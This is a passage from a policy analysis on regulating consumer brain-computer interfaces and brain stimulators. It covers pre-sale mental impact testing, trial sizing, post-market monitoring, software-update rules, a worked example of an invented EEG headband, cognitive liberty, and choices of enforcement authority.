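- **Mental Impact Assessment.** Before a non-medical implant goes on sale, researchers would have to test it for harmful effects on thought, emotion and behaviour, including subtle ones, under realistic conditions of use. Lawmakers could later extend the test to other technologies.
- **Moratorium.** No company could sell such implants until researchers had developed and tried out the assessment, the effects on individuals and society were better understood, and regulators had working institutions.
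- **Child ban.** No company could sell implantable consumer neurotechnology for children.

Advocates of testing before sale argue that brain stimulation bypasses the senses, so people have less control over it than over what they see or hear. Studies of patients may not predict what happens to consumers, who choose their own pattern of use and have no doctor monitoring them. These advocates cite smartphones as a warning, because billions of people adopted them before anyone had run large, careful studies, and later restrictions met heavy resistance. They also reject lawsuits as a substitute for testing, since courts can act only after the harm has occurred.

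EU law already requires makers of non-medical brain stimulators to analyse and reduce psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function. Bublitz and colleagues think this duty entails a comprehensive assessment, but leave the details of the method to academics, clinicians, regulators and industry.

Their proposed ban for children is also ambiguous. The abstract limits it to implants, while the main text suggests banning all non-medical neurodevices for children unless someone can show that they are largely risk-free. A ban on implants is easy to defend, because a child can't properly consent to brain surgery that has no medical purpose. The broader ban could also cover an EEG headband in a school science club.

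### Cost, delay and freedom to choose

Europe's rules on brain stimulators show how precaution can go wrong. In 2022 the European Commission put non-medical stimulators in the highest risk class after six member states submitted five sources. In *From speculation to regulation*, Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues (2026) traced the regulation's list of 12 side effects to an ethics paper and its companion report, which list them in almost the same order. The five sources linked only five of the 12 side effects to the kinds of device the regulation covers. The ethics paper's only citation for "atypical brain development" was an article on normal development and brain lesions that did not study stimulators.

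Devices in the highest risk class nearly always require a clinical investigation, and Rethwilm and colleagues warn that some makers may leave the EU market or never enter it. After reading the list of side effects, one ethics committee suspended its decisions on all brain stimulation research, including studies of medical devices. An official evaluation of EU device law more broadly found unnecessary costs and delays, and the Commission proposed simpler rules in December 2025 (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

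The EU rules generally accept only temporary side effects from these products, but a maker can argue for an exception. On a strict reading, one lasting injury among a million users would be as unacceptable as a thousand. A Mental Impact Assessment should avoid this mistake by stating how common each harm may be. But even Rethwilm and colleagues think lay consumers need the strictest safeguards. They propose separate rules for consumers, commercial professionals and researchers, which would answer much of the scientists' complaint.

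Delay is a serious problem for small firms, which could run out of money while they wait for approval. Flow Neuroscience, which makes a headset that treats depression at home with a weak current, applied for US approval in August 2023 and got a decision 28 months later, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. Bublitz and colleagues accept that testing costs could concentrate the market, and suggest public funding for the tests on condition that the results are open to everyone.

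Orban, in *The Right to Non-Adoption*, argues that Europe loses ground to the US and China by asking for proof of safety before a technology spreads. He proposes experimental zones with lighter rules under public observation. A simpler objection is that adults may already have cosmetic surgery, so they should also be free to choose an implant. Bublitz and colleagues reply that nobody can make an informed choice about an unmeasured risk, and that competition at work could push people into having implants, much as doping spreads in sport. The argument about unmeasured risk justifies testing, but it weakens once researchers have good results. Pressure at work could remain a problem even if implants passed every safety test, though banning employers from requiring them would partly address it.

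For now, the moratorium would cost consumers almost nothing, because no company sells a consumer implant and medical trials could continue. Its weakness is that it might never end. Researchers could study the effects on society for decades without agreeing that they understood them, and a government could keep the ban in place simply by never funding the assessment. The law should therefore set deadlines:

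> No one shall sell or insert a BCI implant for a non-medical purpose until the regulator has published a tested method for assessing its mental effects. The regulator shall publish a draft method within three years. This prohibition ends after six years unless the legislature renews it.

The clause covers implantation as well as sale because US surgeons can generally use an approved medical device for an unapproved purpose. If the prohibition expired, any separate requirement for premarket authorisation would still apply.

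### What is known about long-term safety

Evidence from weeks of home brain stimulation is reassuring, but there is little evidence on use over years. *Home use of low-intensity transcranial electrical stimulation in clinical practice* (Ramasawmy, Bikson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies covering more than 18,000 sessions without a serious adverse event. In one home trial with 1,149 sessions, participants felt brief burning in about 45% of sessions and rated a side effect as severe in about 2%, but nobody suffered lasting harm. Another home trial, with 11 participants, had to stop after five skin lesions.

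Most of the home studies with reassuring safety results involved trained patients and remote supervision. Ramasawmy and colleagues stress that self-directed consumer use differs from this, and that the results apply to consumers only if they follow the tested protocol.

*Long-term use of tDCS* (Malbois, Hurst and colleagues, 2026) reports that most trials of steady-current brain stimulation last no more than about 30 days. One six-month trial had only 11 people in its active group, and a 24-week trial had only seven in one of its groups. Researchers have observed mania or hypomania in some studies. When researchers gave people five sessions a day for ten days, 64.3% developed mild skin inflammation.

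Most trials also measure only the function they are meant to improve. In one experiment, six days of stimulation over the parietal cortex helped people learn a number task but made their use of what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effects. A maker that tested only learning speed would have reported the parietal stimulation as a success and missed the loss of automaticity. Malbois and colleagues still expect stimulation within current safety limits to have low overall risk and reversible effects.

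The EU's scientific committee on health and emerging risks reached a similar view after reviewing 907 sources. In its preliminary opinion, the committee found strong evidence that stimulation is safe under professional supervision, but little information on non-medical use, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*. Rethwilm and colleagues report that the committee found no evidence of persistent harm under standard conditions, but considered the risks of frequent long-term use uncertain.

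There is hardly any long-term safety evidence on consumer EEG feedback. The most likely harms are anxiety about scores, lost sleep and unwanted use. Most published trials of meditation headbands were small, lasted weeks and tested for benefits. The ethics paper behind the EU's list links fatigue, anxiety, irritability and headaches with neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain signals. The paper was not a safety review and can't show how often these effects occur.

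### Methods from drug and gambling research

US regulators can require a study of abuse potential for a new drug that acts on the brain. Typically, experienced recreational drug users take the new drug, a placebo and a drug with a known potential for abuse, in random order and without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each one from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and say whether they would take it again. If they don't rate the known drug well above the placebo, the study was not sensitive enough to clear the new one.

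A study of a brain stimulator could compare real stimulation, sham stimulation and a fast slot-style game played for points. It would need to measure wanting as well as liking, because a device can increase wanting without increasing pleasure. Researchers could measure wanting with a "progressive ratio" task, in which each extra minute of stimulation requires more button presses than the last. The point at which participants give up indicates how much they want another minute. The task should take place in a clinic under a strict dose limit.

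Flow's trial is a useful starting point for a longer study at home. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) reports that 174 people with depression took part remotely. They received real or sham stimulation for ten weeks and could then use the real device for another ten. Researchers measured depression, mania, suicidal thoughts, anxiety and memory, but the schedule of tests lists no scale for compulsive use or withdrawal.

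The sham headset raised the current for 30 seconds and then faded it out, so it would feel real at first. The FDA was still uncertain about the benefit, partly because participants may have worked out which treatment they had (unblinding). A Mental Impact Assessment should report how many participants, when asked, correctly guessed their group.

The trial also excluded daily smokers and people with current substance abuse, obsessive compulsive disorder or a history of mania. Excluding them may be sensible in a depression trial, but some of these people may be especially prone to compulsive use, and shops will sell them consumer devices. Tests of those devices should include them under closer supervision.

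Malbois and colleagues think long-term home trials should recruit only people with a medical condition, because the uncertain risks aren't justified for enhancement. But Bublitz and colleagues warn that results from patients may not apply to consumers. If regulators followed both views, they could never test a consumer stimulator properly. A reasonable compromise is to start healthy adults on short supervised sessions and lengthen them only if no serious problems appear. This would be safer than the unsupervised use that already occurs.

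A scale for measuring loss of control over BCI use can draw on gambling and gaming research. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder by impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, normally over 12 months. A BCI scale should keep the questions about control and harm but drop those about borrowing money. It should not count frequent use or strong attachment as symptoms. A 12-week trial can find early signs of a disorder, but a diagnosis normally requires 12 months of symptoms.

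To test for withdrawal, researchers could randomly choose half the users to stop after 12 weeks, then ask all users about mood, sleep and craving every day for two weeks. With a stimulator, they could switch the chosen users to sham stimulation without telling them when. Sleep-drug trials distinguish between sleep returning to its original level after a person stops, which means the person has only lost the benefit, and sleep becoming worse than before the trial, which suggests rebound insomnia. Rebound insomnia could push the person back to the product.

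The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns against measuring people against a "normal" brain. Trials would avoid this by comparing participants with their own condition before the trial, as well as with a control group. Bublitz and colleagues also recommend interviewing users in detail about their experience, which could reveal changes that no questionnaire covers.

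### Outcomes to measure

Researchers should decide which outcomes to measure before the trial begins, so that the manufacturer can't choose the most flattering ones later. The thresholds below are suggestions that pilot studies would need to check.

| Outcome | What counts as a case | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Regretted use | The user wishes they had stopped earlier, or not started, in at least a quarter of sampled sessions | Questions the next day about randomly chosen sessions |
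| Failed attempts to stop | The user tries to stop or cut down at least twice in 12 weeks and fails each time | Weekly questions, checked against device logs |
| Lost sleep | Average sleep falls by at least 30 minutes a night for two weeks | A sleep diary and another company's tracker |
| Change in mood | The user crosses a preset threshold on a depression or mania scale | Regular questionnaires, followed by a clinician's call |
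| Compulsive use | Attempts to stop fail, and the user continues despite harm they recognise | Questionnaires and an interview |

### Why a good trial needs about 3,000 people

Suppose 3% of people in the control group develop compulsive use, and the trial should detect a rise to 5%. The control group needs a comparable product, such as the same headset with sham stimulation or without adaptive features, because people with no headset can't use one compulsively. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size), the number needed in each group is:

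n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

A trial would need only about 190 people in each group to detect a rise from 3% to 10%, but about 5,300 in each to detect a rise from 3% to 4%. If Flow's 174 participants had been split evenly, the trial could have reliably detected a rise from 3% only if the rate reached about 15%.

The standard for passing a trial matters as much as the trial's size. If a regulator blocked a product only when a trial showed a statistically significant rise, a maker could pass by running a trial too small to detect one. The maker should instead have to show that the 95% confidence interval excludes a rise of two percentage points or more. If the true rate is 3% in both groups, this takes about 1,140 people per group for the same 80% chance of passing.

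Suppose a trial needs 1,500 people to finish in each of two groups, a fifth of recruits drop out, and each recruit costs $500 in equipment, payments and staff time. The maker would have to recruit 3,750 people and spend nearly $1.9 million. That is almost a fifth of annual revenue for a firm that sells 20,000 headsets a year at $499, and almost twice the annual revenue of one that sells 2,000.

Makers could reduce the cost by sharing a control group. Separate trials of four similar products would need 12,000 people, but a joint trial with one control group would need about 7,500. Firms that license the same decoder and stimulation software could also share some of the tests. Public money should cover much of the remaining cost for small firms, and an independent body should run the trial and publish the results. The 1% research levy on 100,000 headsets would pay for only about a quarter of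 one full trial, so some of the money would have to come from general taxation.

These costs are a good reason to reserve the full assessment for implants and devices that can reach the reward circuits. Makers of ordinary headbands could run smaller trials of regretted use, which is much more common and so easier to detect.

### What only monitoring after sale can find

If none of 1,500 users in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. Researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000. According to Medical Economics (2025), Flow says more than 55,000 people have used its headset, which is over 300 times the number in its trial.

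The approval order for Flow's depression headset shows how regulators can monitor a product after it goes on sale. The FDA (2025) requires the company to report within 30 days when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The company also has to state each year how many headsets it sold, which is needed to work out how common injuries are. The FDA can withdraw approval if the company breaks these conditions. Americans need a prescription for the headset, but Europeans can order it from the company's website for €459, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025).

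Monitoring that relies on complaints will miss most mild harms. Flow Neuroscience's *Flow FL-100 is now FDA-Approved* gives a self-reported side-effect rate of 4.5% among more than 40,000 users. In the home trial, researchers asked about side effects, and people reported burning in 45% of the 1,149 sessions. The studies differ, but the gap suggests that many people don't report a mild effect unless someone asks.

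Malbois and colleagues suggest a national register through which users of home stimulators could learn of newly proven risks. It could also send volunteers a short questionnaire every three months, including after they stop using the device, since people who quit because of a bad experience would otherwise be missing from the data. Registration should be automatic for implants. The register needs contact details, the model and the software version, but no brain recordings.

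Researchers also need to know how people actually use the products. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Non-Invasive Neuromodulation of the Central Nervous System* (2015), one participant asked what would happen if someone used a 20-minute device for eight hours. Usage logs could show how often people try:

> The maker shall give approved independent researchers secure access to records of session times, stimulation doses, software versions and attempts to exceed a limit. The records shall exclude names and recordings of nervous-system activity. Researchers may link these records to a person's registry answers only with that person's consent. They may publish their results without the maker's approval.

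The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to access data held by the largest online platforms. Access to BCI logs would need similar safeguards, because a record of when someone sleeps or uses a mood device can be sensitive even if it doesn't include the person's name.

### Which updates need a new test

The FDA requires Flow to make a new submission before any change that affects the headset's safety or effectiveness. This is more workable than tobacco law's rule that any modification creates a new product, but makers may disagree about what "affects" safety. A BCI law should name the changes:

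| Update | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Security or bug fix that leaves output and stimulation unchanged | Release it immediately and keep a record |
| New decoder for an existing score or command | Test it on stored recordings and publish any change in accuracy |
| New reward feature, or a new objective for adaptive content | Run a randomised trial with a small share of consenting users before general release |
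| Higher dose, new stimulation target or new closed-loop stimulation | Repeat the relevant parts of the premarket test |

Small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raises average use by 3%, people end up using the product 34% more, though no single update looks important. The same can happen without any update if the software keeps learning from its users. The comparison should therefore always be with the last version that passed a full test:

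> The maker must repeat the test of mental effects if the combined changes since the last tested version raise average daily use or average stimulation dose by more than 10%, or if monitoring finds a serious new risk. The maker may release an urgent security fix before completing a test, but the fix must not include other changes.

A sleep headband that reached the 10% trigger might easily pass. The last part of the clause stops a maker from hiding a new reward feature inside a security fix.

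*Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sirbu, Morley and colleagues, 2025) recommends that implants accept wireless updates for at least 12 to 15 years, and says that resetting an implant after a failed update must never require surgery. An implant should therefore keep a working copy of its last tested software and return to it automatically if an update fails.

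## Putting the rules together and enforcing them

Many of the draft clauses on ownership, switching, engagement, stimulation and testing would apply to the same product, and some of them conflict. An invented example is Wren, an EEG headband that a company with 25 staff sells for $299. The price includes sleep and focus scores, and a subscription of $10 a month adds coaching. The company sells 30,000 headbands in three years, and its revenue reaches about $5 million a year.

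### Launch with a free tier

Wren records nervous-system activity to produce a score, so the basic duties apply from the first sale, whatever the company claims about it. The scores must work offline. The company must show buyers the date when support for the headband will end, deposit its code with an escrow agent, and hold evidence for its claims about sleep and focus. It may charge for coaching, since buyers knew the price in advance. But the scores came with the headband, so the company can't later move them into the subscription or withhold them from users who won't let it train its models on their recordings.

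An inspector would buy a headband from an ordinary shop, disconnect it from the internet and try each function that the company advertised on the day of purchase. Companies would most likely evade this test by gradually making the free tier worse. After a few updates, a score that took a second might take a minute, and a year of history might shrink to a week, even though no update removed a function. The inspector can catch this by keeping one headband on its original software and comparing it with an updated one.

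### An app store

In the second year the company opens an app store and keeps 20% of each sale. The most popular app is a game from an outside studio that gives the player a prize whenever her attention starts to drop. The ban on using neural signals to prolong use should stop this, but the draft binds "a maker", and the studio makes no hardware. The law therefore needs another clause:

> Anyone who supplies software for a BCI in the course of a business has the maker's duties for that software. A store operator must stop offering software within two working days after the regulator notifies it of a breach.

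The inspector would rerun stored sessions with the EEG signals swapped. If the prizes arrive at different moments, the game is using neural data to time them. A studio might disguise this by having the game read a harmless-sounding number, such as "difficulty", that Wren's decoder calculated from the EEG. The inspector therefore has to trace every input back to its sensor. If the studio times its prizes by the player's taps instead, it complies with this ban, and only general consumer law applies to the game.

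The switching rule also lets outside apps receive live signals, which creates a security risk. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Nita Farahany describes an experiment in which researchers flashed numbers at gamers too briefly for them to notice and worked out their PINs from the headset recordings with high accuracy. She cautions that other researchers need to replicate the result. The store should still check what an app displays as well as what data it receives, and users should be able to withhold raw signals from any app.

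### A stimulation module

In the third year, the company starts selling a $149 module that clips onto the headband and passes 2 milliamps through the forehead for 20 minutes to "sharpen focus". In the EU, this puts the module in the highest risk class. Under the draft rules, the company must build in limits on current, session length and total dose, and test the module's mental effects in home use before selling it. The company would not need to run a trial of 3,000 people, because the current is too diffuse to target the deep reward circuits.

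The inspector would take a module from ordinary stock, connect it to a resistor in place of a head, and load software that requests 4 milliamps and then several sessions in a row. The current should stay at 2 milliamps and stop at the daily limit. She should then remove the battery, put it back, and try again to check whether this resets the dose counter.

The company might label the module "for research use only", or have a sister company sell it as an unrelated accessory. Home deliveries and advertisements on consumer websites would show that the module is being sold to consumers despite the label. If a sister company sells it, shared directors or a headband socket that fits only the module would reveal the connection.

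### Bankruptcy

Six months later the company runs out of money and its servers shut down. The offline functions keep working, and any blocks users have set stay in force because the headband itself stores them. After 30 days without a successor, the escrow agent releases the code to owners and repairers, and an approved maintainer receives the key that signs updates. If the company had set aside $6 for each headband, $180,000 would be available to run the servers for two years.

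A regulator can't make a bankrupt company prepare, so the important checks have to happen before bankruptcy. Each year, the escrow agent should build the software from the deposit alone and install it on a headband bought from a shop. Investors might also move the decoder into a new firm and leave the support duties with the old one. A cheap sale shortly before bankruptcy is a warning sign, and the regulator can compare the new firm's code with the deposit. If the code matches, the new firm has acquired the product line and takes on the support duties.

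The recordings may be the most valuable asset left. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business, including customers' genetic data, despite objections from several states. A BCI law should give users a choice:

> Recordings of nervous-system activity, and estimates derived from them, shall not pass to a buyer or creditor unless the user agrees after learning who would receive them. The company or its administrator shall offer each user a copy of their data and delete the data of users who do not agree.

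### When an owner wants to remove a limit

The draft ownership rules let a Wren owner modify her headband and forbid the company to stop her with a technical lock. But the stimulation limits have to apply to every app, and a block on games has to stay in place until it expires, even if she wants to install software that lacks the block. If the right to modify takes priority, she can remove the block when she most wants to play, or install an app that makes her problem worse. If the limits take priority and the company controls them, it can use the lock that enforces them to keep out repairers and rival apps, and call every restriction a safety measure.

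Supporters of cognitive liberty would let her decide. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* uses the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz's definition of cognitive liberty, which includes both a right to use neurotechnology to change one's mental states and a right to refuse it. Supporters consider this liberty the basis of other freedoms because people who don't control their own minds can't make much use of free speech or a free vote. Bublitz also co-wrote the proposal for a moratorium on consumer implants, so someone can support cognitive liberty and still want products tested first.

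Farahany has developed the idea furthest. In Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), an interview about her book of that name, she defines it as a right to access and change our own brains and to be protected from others doing so. According to Duke Law Magazine's *Q&A*, this includes a right to enhance or diminish one's own brain activity. Her examples of changing one's brain range from drinking a glass of wine to going to law school. On this view, a government that lets adults drink alcohol needs a good reason to stop them from stimulating their own brains with a legal electrical current.

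Her account combines three rights, and she told the Carnegie Council that only freedom of thought, which protects a narrow core of thoughts and mental images, is absolute. Mental privacy must be balanced against other interests, and self-determination gives way to a strong enough public interest. She also thinks the law should put default terms in the individual's favour, and says companies already manipulate people with techniques such as autoplay and carefully timed notifications. Her view therefore supports a ban on compulsive design as well as a right to modify.

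Farahany argues that one person's cognitive liberty doesn't reduce anyone else's, but that seems too optimistic. If half an office uses stimulators to work longer, the other half may feel that they have to as well. One person's wishes can also conflict over time. The family of the woman with the thalamic electrode could not decide whether to hand over her stimulator just by respecting her choices, because she had asked them both to give it to her and to keep it from her.

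People who take a public health view judge a rule by its effect on all users, most of whom will never change a setting. They would add that families and health services bear some of the burden when people harm themselves. Ramasawmy and colleagues report that people who stimulate their own brains without supervision tend to have longer and more numerous sessions, sometimes more than 100. A hundred sessions is only about five months of weekday use. These users generally tolerate it well, but nobody knows the long-term effects of such large cumulative doses. The same users told researchers that they wanted tighter oversight and found unregulated devices from unknown suppliers unacceptable.

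There are also few people who build their own stimulation devices. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* describes home-built stimulation as a subculture that never gained wide appeal, and says people now more commonly buy ready-made devices. A rule that restricts what companies sell but lets individuals tinker would therefore protect most users.

### Four ways to reconcile freedom and protection

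For stimulators, the best approach is to cap the current in hardware and leave the software above it open. The simplest cap is a resistor. With a 20-volt supply and a 10,000-ohm resistor, no program can push more than 2 milliamps through the wearer, even if the skin has no resistance. If skin and electrodes add 5,000 ohms, the current falls to about 1.3 milliamps, so most makers would prefer a circuit that holds the current steady below a fixed ceiling. A daily dose limit is harder to build, because it needs a clock and a memory that ordinary software can't rewrite. A determined owner could solder around the cap, but she couldn't remove it on impulse through an app. Hardware caps don't help with compulsive apps, because a circuit can't distinguish them from good ones.

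For apps, limits that only the user can set and that take time to lift are better, because they enforce a decision she made herself. To prevent her from bypassing a limit, the small permanent program that starts the headband has to check for an unexpired limit before it accepts unofficial software, and the headband needs a clock that she can't set forward. Setting a limit should require the wearer's own PIN, because a controlling partner might try to impose one on her.

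These limits help only people who realise they need them. Levin (2023), in *Are You Out of Your Mind?*, calls it a fallacy that privacy means individual control, and argues that technology companies have taught people to see managing their privacy as their own responsibility. The same criticism applies to limits on use. Farahany also says the burden can't fall on individuals.

Duties on sellers fill this gap. A business that sells an unlocking kit would commit an offence, but an owner who removes a limit from her own headband would not. US copyright law hampers repair, and to avoid doing the same, a BCI law should ban only products whose main purpose is to defeat a protective limit. People who publish code for free should be exempt, since the open-source insulin systems began that way. A company could exploit this exemption by giving away the unlocking code and selling a stronger module that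 needs it. In that case, the regulator would look at who paid the programmers.

Children need stricter rules because the argument from self-determination is weaker for them. Shops should not sell stimulators for children's non-medical use, and a child's headband should run only official software until the wearer turns 18. A parent could still let a child use an adult's headband. The headband could identify the wearer from brain signals, but that would require collecting more neural data from children, so a PIN is better, even though it is easier to bypass.

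These approaches can work together, because each covers a different risk:

> Owners may install any software on their devices. The device must prevent any software from exceeding the regulator's stimulation limits or removing a user's block before it expires. The maker must not be able to set, extend or lift a user's block.

> A business must not supply a product whose main purpose is to defeat these limits. Owners do not commit an offence by modifying their own devices for their own use.

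The first paragraph should override the general right to modify, but only for these two limits. A maker could not use safety to justify locking anything else.

### Choosing an enforcer

| Authority | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Advertising, subscriptions, support and engagement-driven design | Usually has little expertise in neural signals |
| Medical devices | Stimulation limits, trials and injury reports | Procedures too slow and costly for simple headbands |
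| Data protection | Recordings, inferences and exports | Little power over repairs, current or server closures |
| Competition | App store terms and access to phones | Cases take years, and few BCI makers dominate a market |

*The regulation of cognitive enhancement devices* argues for extending medical-device law to products such as brain stimulators sold for enhancement. Its reasons are that these products work in the same or similar ways as medical devices and carry similar risks, and that the line between treatment and enhancement is arbitrary. The argument is sound for Wren's stimulation module, but the original headband only records, so it doesn't carry those risks. CFG thinks applying the EU's whole medical-device regulation to wellness products would be disproportionate. It proposes a separate framework with EU-level oversight, mandatory labels and stricter rules on claims.

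A consumer authority should lead, because consumer protection covers more of the events in Wren's life than medical-device or data protection rules do. It should refer issues with stimulators to the medical-device regulator and issues with recordings to the data protection authority, and the three should share test results and complaints. Otherwise a company could tell one regulator that its product is a medical device and another that it is a toy. A single place to complain would also help owners, who can't be expected to know whether a headband that stops working is a consumer problem or a data problem.

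### Britain's planned guidance

Britain is approaching neurotechnology through its existing data protection law. Orrick's *Neurodata, Neurotechnology and Data Protection in the UK* (2023) reported that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expected to publish guidance on neurodata by 2025. One version of the ICO's schedule put the public consultation in October 2026. LaCasse reports that the target is now early 2027. The ICO says it wants to give companies certainty before these products are widely used, but each delay leaves it less time to do so.

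British law doesn't automatically give neural data the extra protection it gives "special category" data such as health records. Ministers can now add it to that category under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026). The law firm advises companies to treat neural data as special category data already, and to write a detailed impact assessment for each project. Canada has moved faster. In February 2026, its privacy commissioner added neural data to the kinds of information it generally considers sensitive, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Beyond Classification*.

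To prepare its guidance, the ICO commissioned a citizens' jury, in which 20 members of the public heard from experts and discussed neurotechnology over three online sessions. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* reports that most jurors opposed a blanket ban, which they compared to "banning the internet". Several wanted stricter standards for devices that both read and stimulate, and many wanted limits on collecting children's data. Jurors also scored six possible safeguards, and the three that regulators or lawmakers would have to introduce scored higher than the three that companies could adopt. The jury was too small to represent the country, but its members had more time to think about the subject than most poll respondents.

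Some jurors preferred case-by-case approval but doubted that the ICO, with about 1,000 staff, could handle it. Random checks would need fewer people. For Wren, an ICO inspector could ask for the impact assessment and compare it with the data the headband actually sends. The inspector should look hardest at the closed-loop functions. SCL's *ICO issues report warning of dangers of discrimination in neurotechnologies* says the regulator saw heightened risks in these functions, both from automated processing and from companies starting to use data for purposes other than the one they collected it for.

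The 2025 Act also expanded the ICO's investigatory powers, according to National Law Review's *UK ICO Seeks Feedback on New Draft Enforcement Guidance* (2025). But guidance can only explain existing law, so Parliament would have to create any duty for companies to cap a current, support a headband for five years or deposit their code.

### Penalties and private claims

The FTC usually can't fine a company for an unfair or deceptive act until it has obtained an order against that company. It can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. For Wren's maker, that would be up to $500,000.

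A juror in the Nesta study suggested taking away a company's licence to trade in the UK, which might worry the company more than a fine. A ban on new sales would have a similar effect, and a regulator can impose it quickly. But if the company then collapsed, its existing customers would lose support, so the order should stop sales while requiring the company to keep its servers running. The FTC has made companies delete models trained on data they obtained improperly. Deleting a BCI's decoder could disable every headset that uses it, so the regulator should give the company time to build a replacement from lawful data.

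Private lawsuits can reach companies that a regulator overlooks. Illinois lets people sue over misuse of biometric data such as face scans, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Paying $1,000 to each of Wren's 30,000 device owners would take $30 million, or six years of the company's revenue, so most owners would collect very little. A BCI law should instead let owners sue to recover what they have lost, for example through a refund, a copy of their data or the return of a function, and leave larger penalties to the regulator.

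Unions and consumer groups should be able to bring claims too. Farahany describes workers at an Australian mine who blocked headwear that tracks fatigue from brain activity. They could do this because their union had the right to review new technology. An individual worker would have found it much harder to refuse.

### State and federal law

American states can regulate products sold within their borders, even those made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork from pigs raised in other states, and the same reasoning would probably let a state require headbands to work offline.

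Federal medical-device law is a bigger obstacle. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that once the FDA grants a device full premarket approval, people can't bring state claims that would add to or change the federal safety requirements. If Wren's module received that approval, a state's dose limit might no longer apply to it, and an injured owner might lose the right to sue. State rules on subscriptions and data exports would probably still apply, since they don't concern safety or effectiveness.

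The World Economic Forum wants countries to avoid fragmented rules, and a small company would also prefer one American law to fifty. But Congress could agree on a single law by adopting the weakest version. It would do better to set minimum duties and let states add to them. Only the format for exported data should be the same in every state, because competing formats would make it harder for users to switch to another company's device.

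### Imports sold online

A foreign seller with no office or assets in a country can ignore its fines. *Stakeholder perspectives on non-invasive brain stimulation* describes a growing market in home stimulators, many of which lack adequate certification. The largest direct-to-consumer seller in that market was already selling tens of thousands of items a year.

The duties therefore have to fall on someone the regulator can act against. Since December 2024, EU law has required most consumer products to have a responsible business in the EU, and online marketplaces must act within two working days on an order to remove a dangerous product. A BCI law should also make a marketplace liable if it sells a headband that has no such business. Sellers often return under a new brand name, but the regulator can recognise the product by its radio certification number or by the digital key used to sign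 its app.

Regulators could also stop sales through phone app stores, because many headbands are of little use without an app. Apple and Google could refuse new downloads in the affected country. Unless the device is dangerous, they should let existing owners keep the app and receive security fixes, so that the regulator doesn't disable products that people bought in good faith.

### Rules that favour large firms

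Compliance costs burden small firms most. Lewis Silkin counts 54 dedicated neurotechnology companies in the UK with a combined turnover of about £120 million, or £2.2 million each on average. If compliance cost £150,000 a year, that would be about 7% of the average firm's turnover, but less than 0.01% for a company with a turnover of £2 billion.

Since the law can't sensibly exempt small makers, it should lower their costs. Besides free export software, the regulator can publish standard contracts and a test kit that companies can run before an inspector does. CFG also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. These should be open to outside scrutiny, because a company that spends months working with a regulator may learn how to influence it.

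Farahany proposes tax incentives for companies whose profits depend on collecting personal data. She thinks Apple can protect cognitive liberty more easily than Meta, which makes its money from advertising. But an ordinary tax deduction mainly helps companies that make a profit, and most BCI start-ups probably don't. Grants for independent tests or shared export tools would reach them sooner, and the public would get the results.
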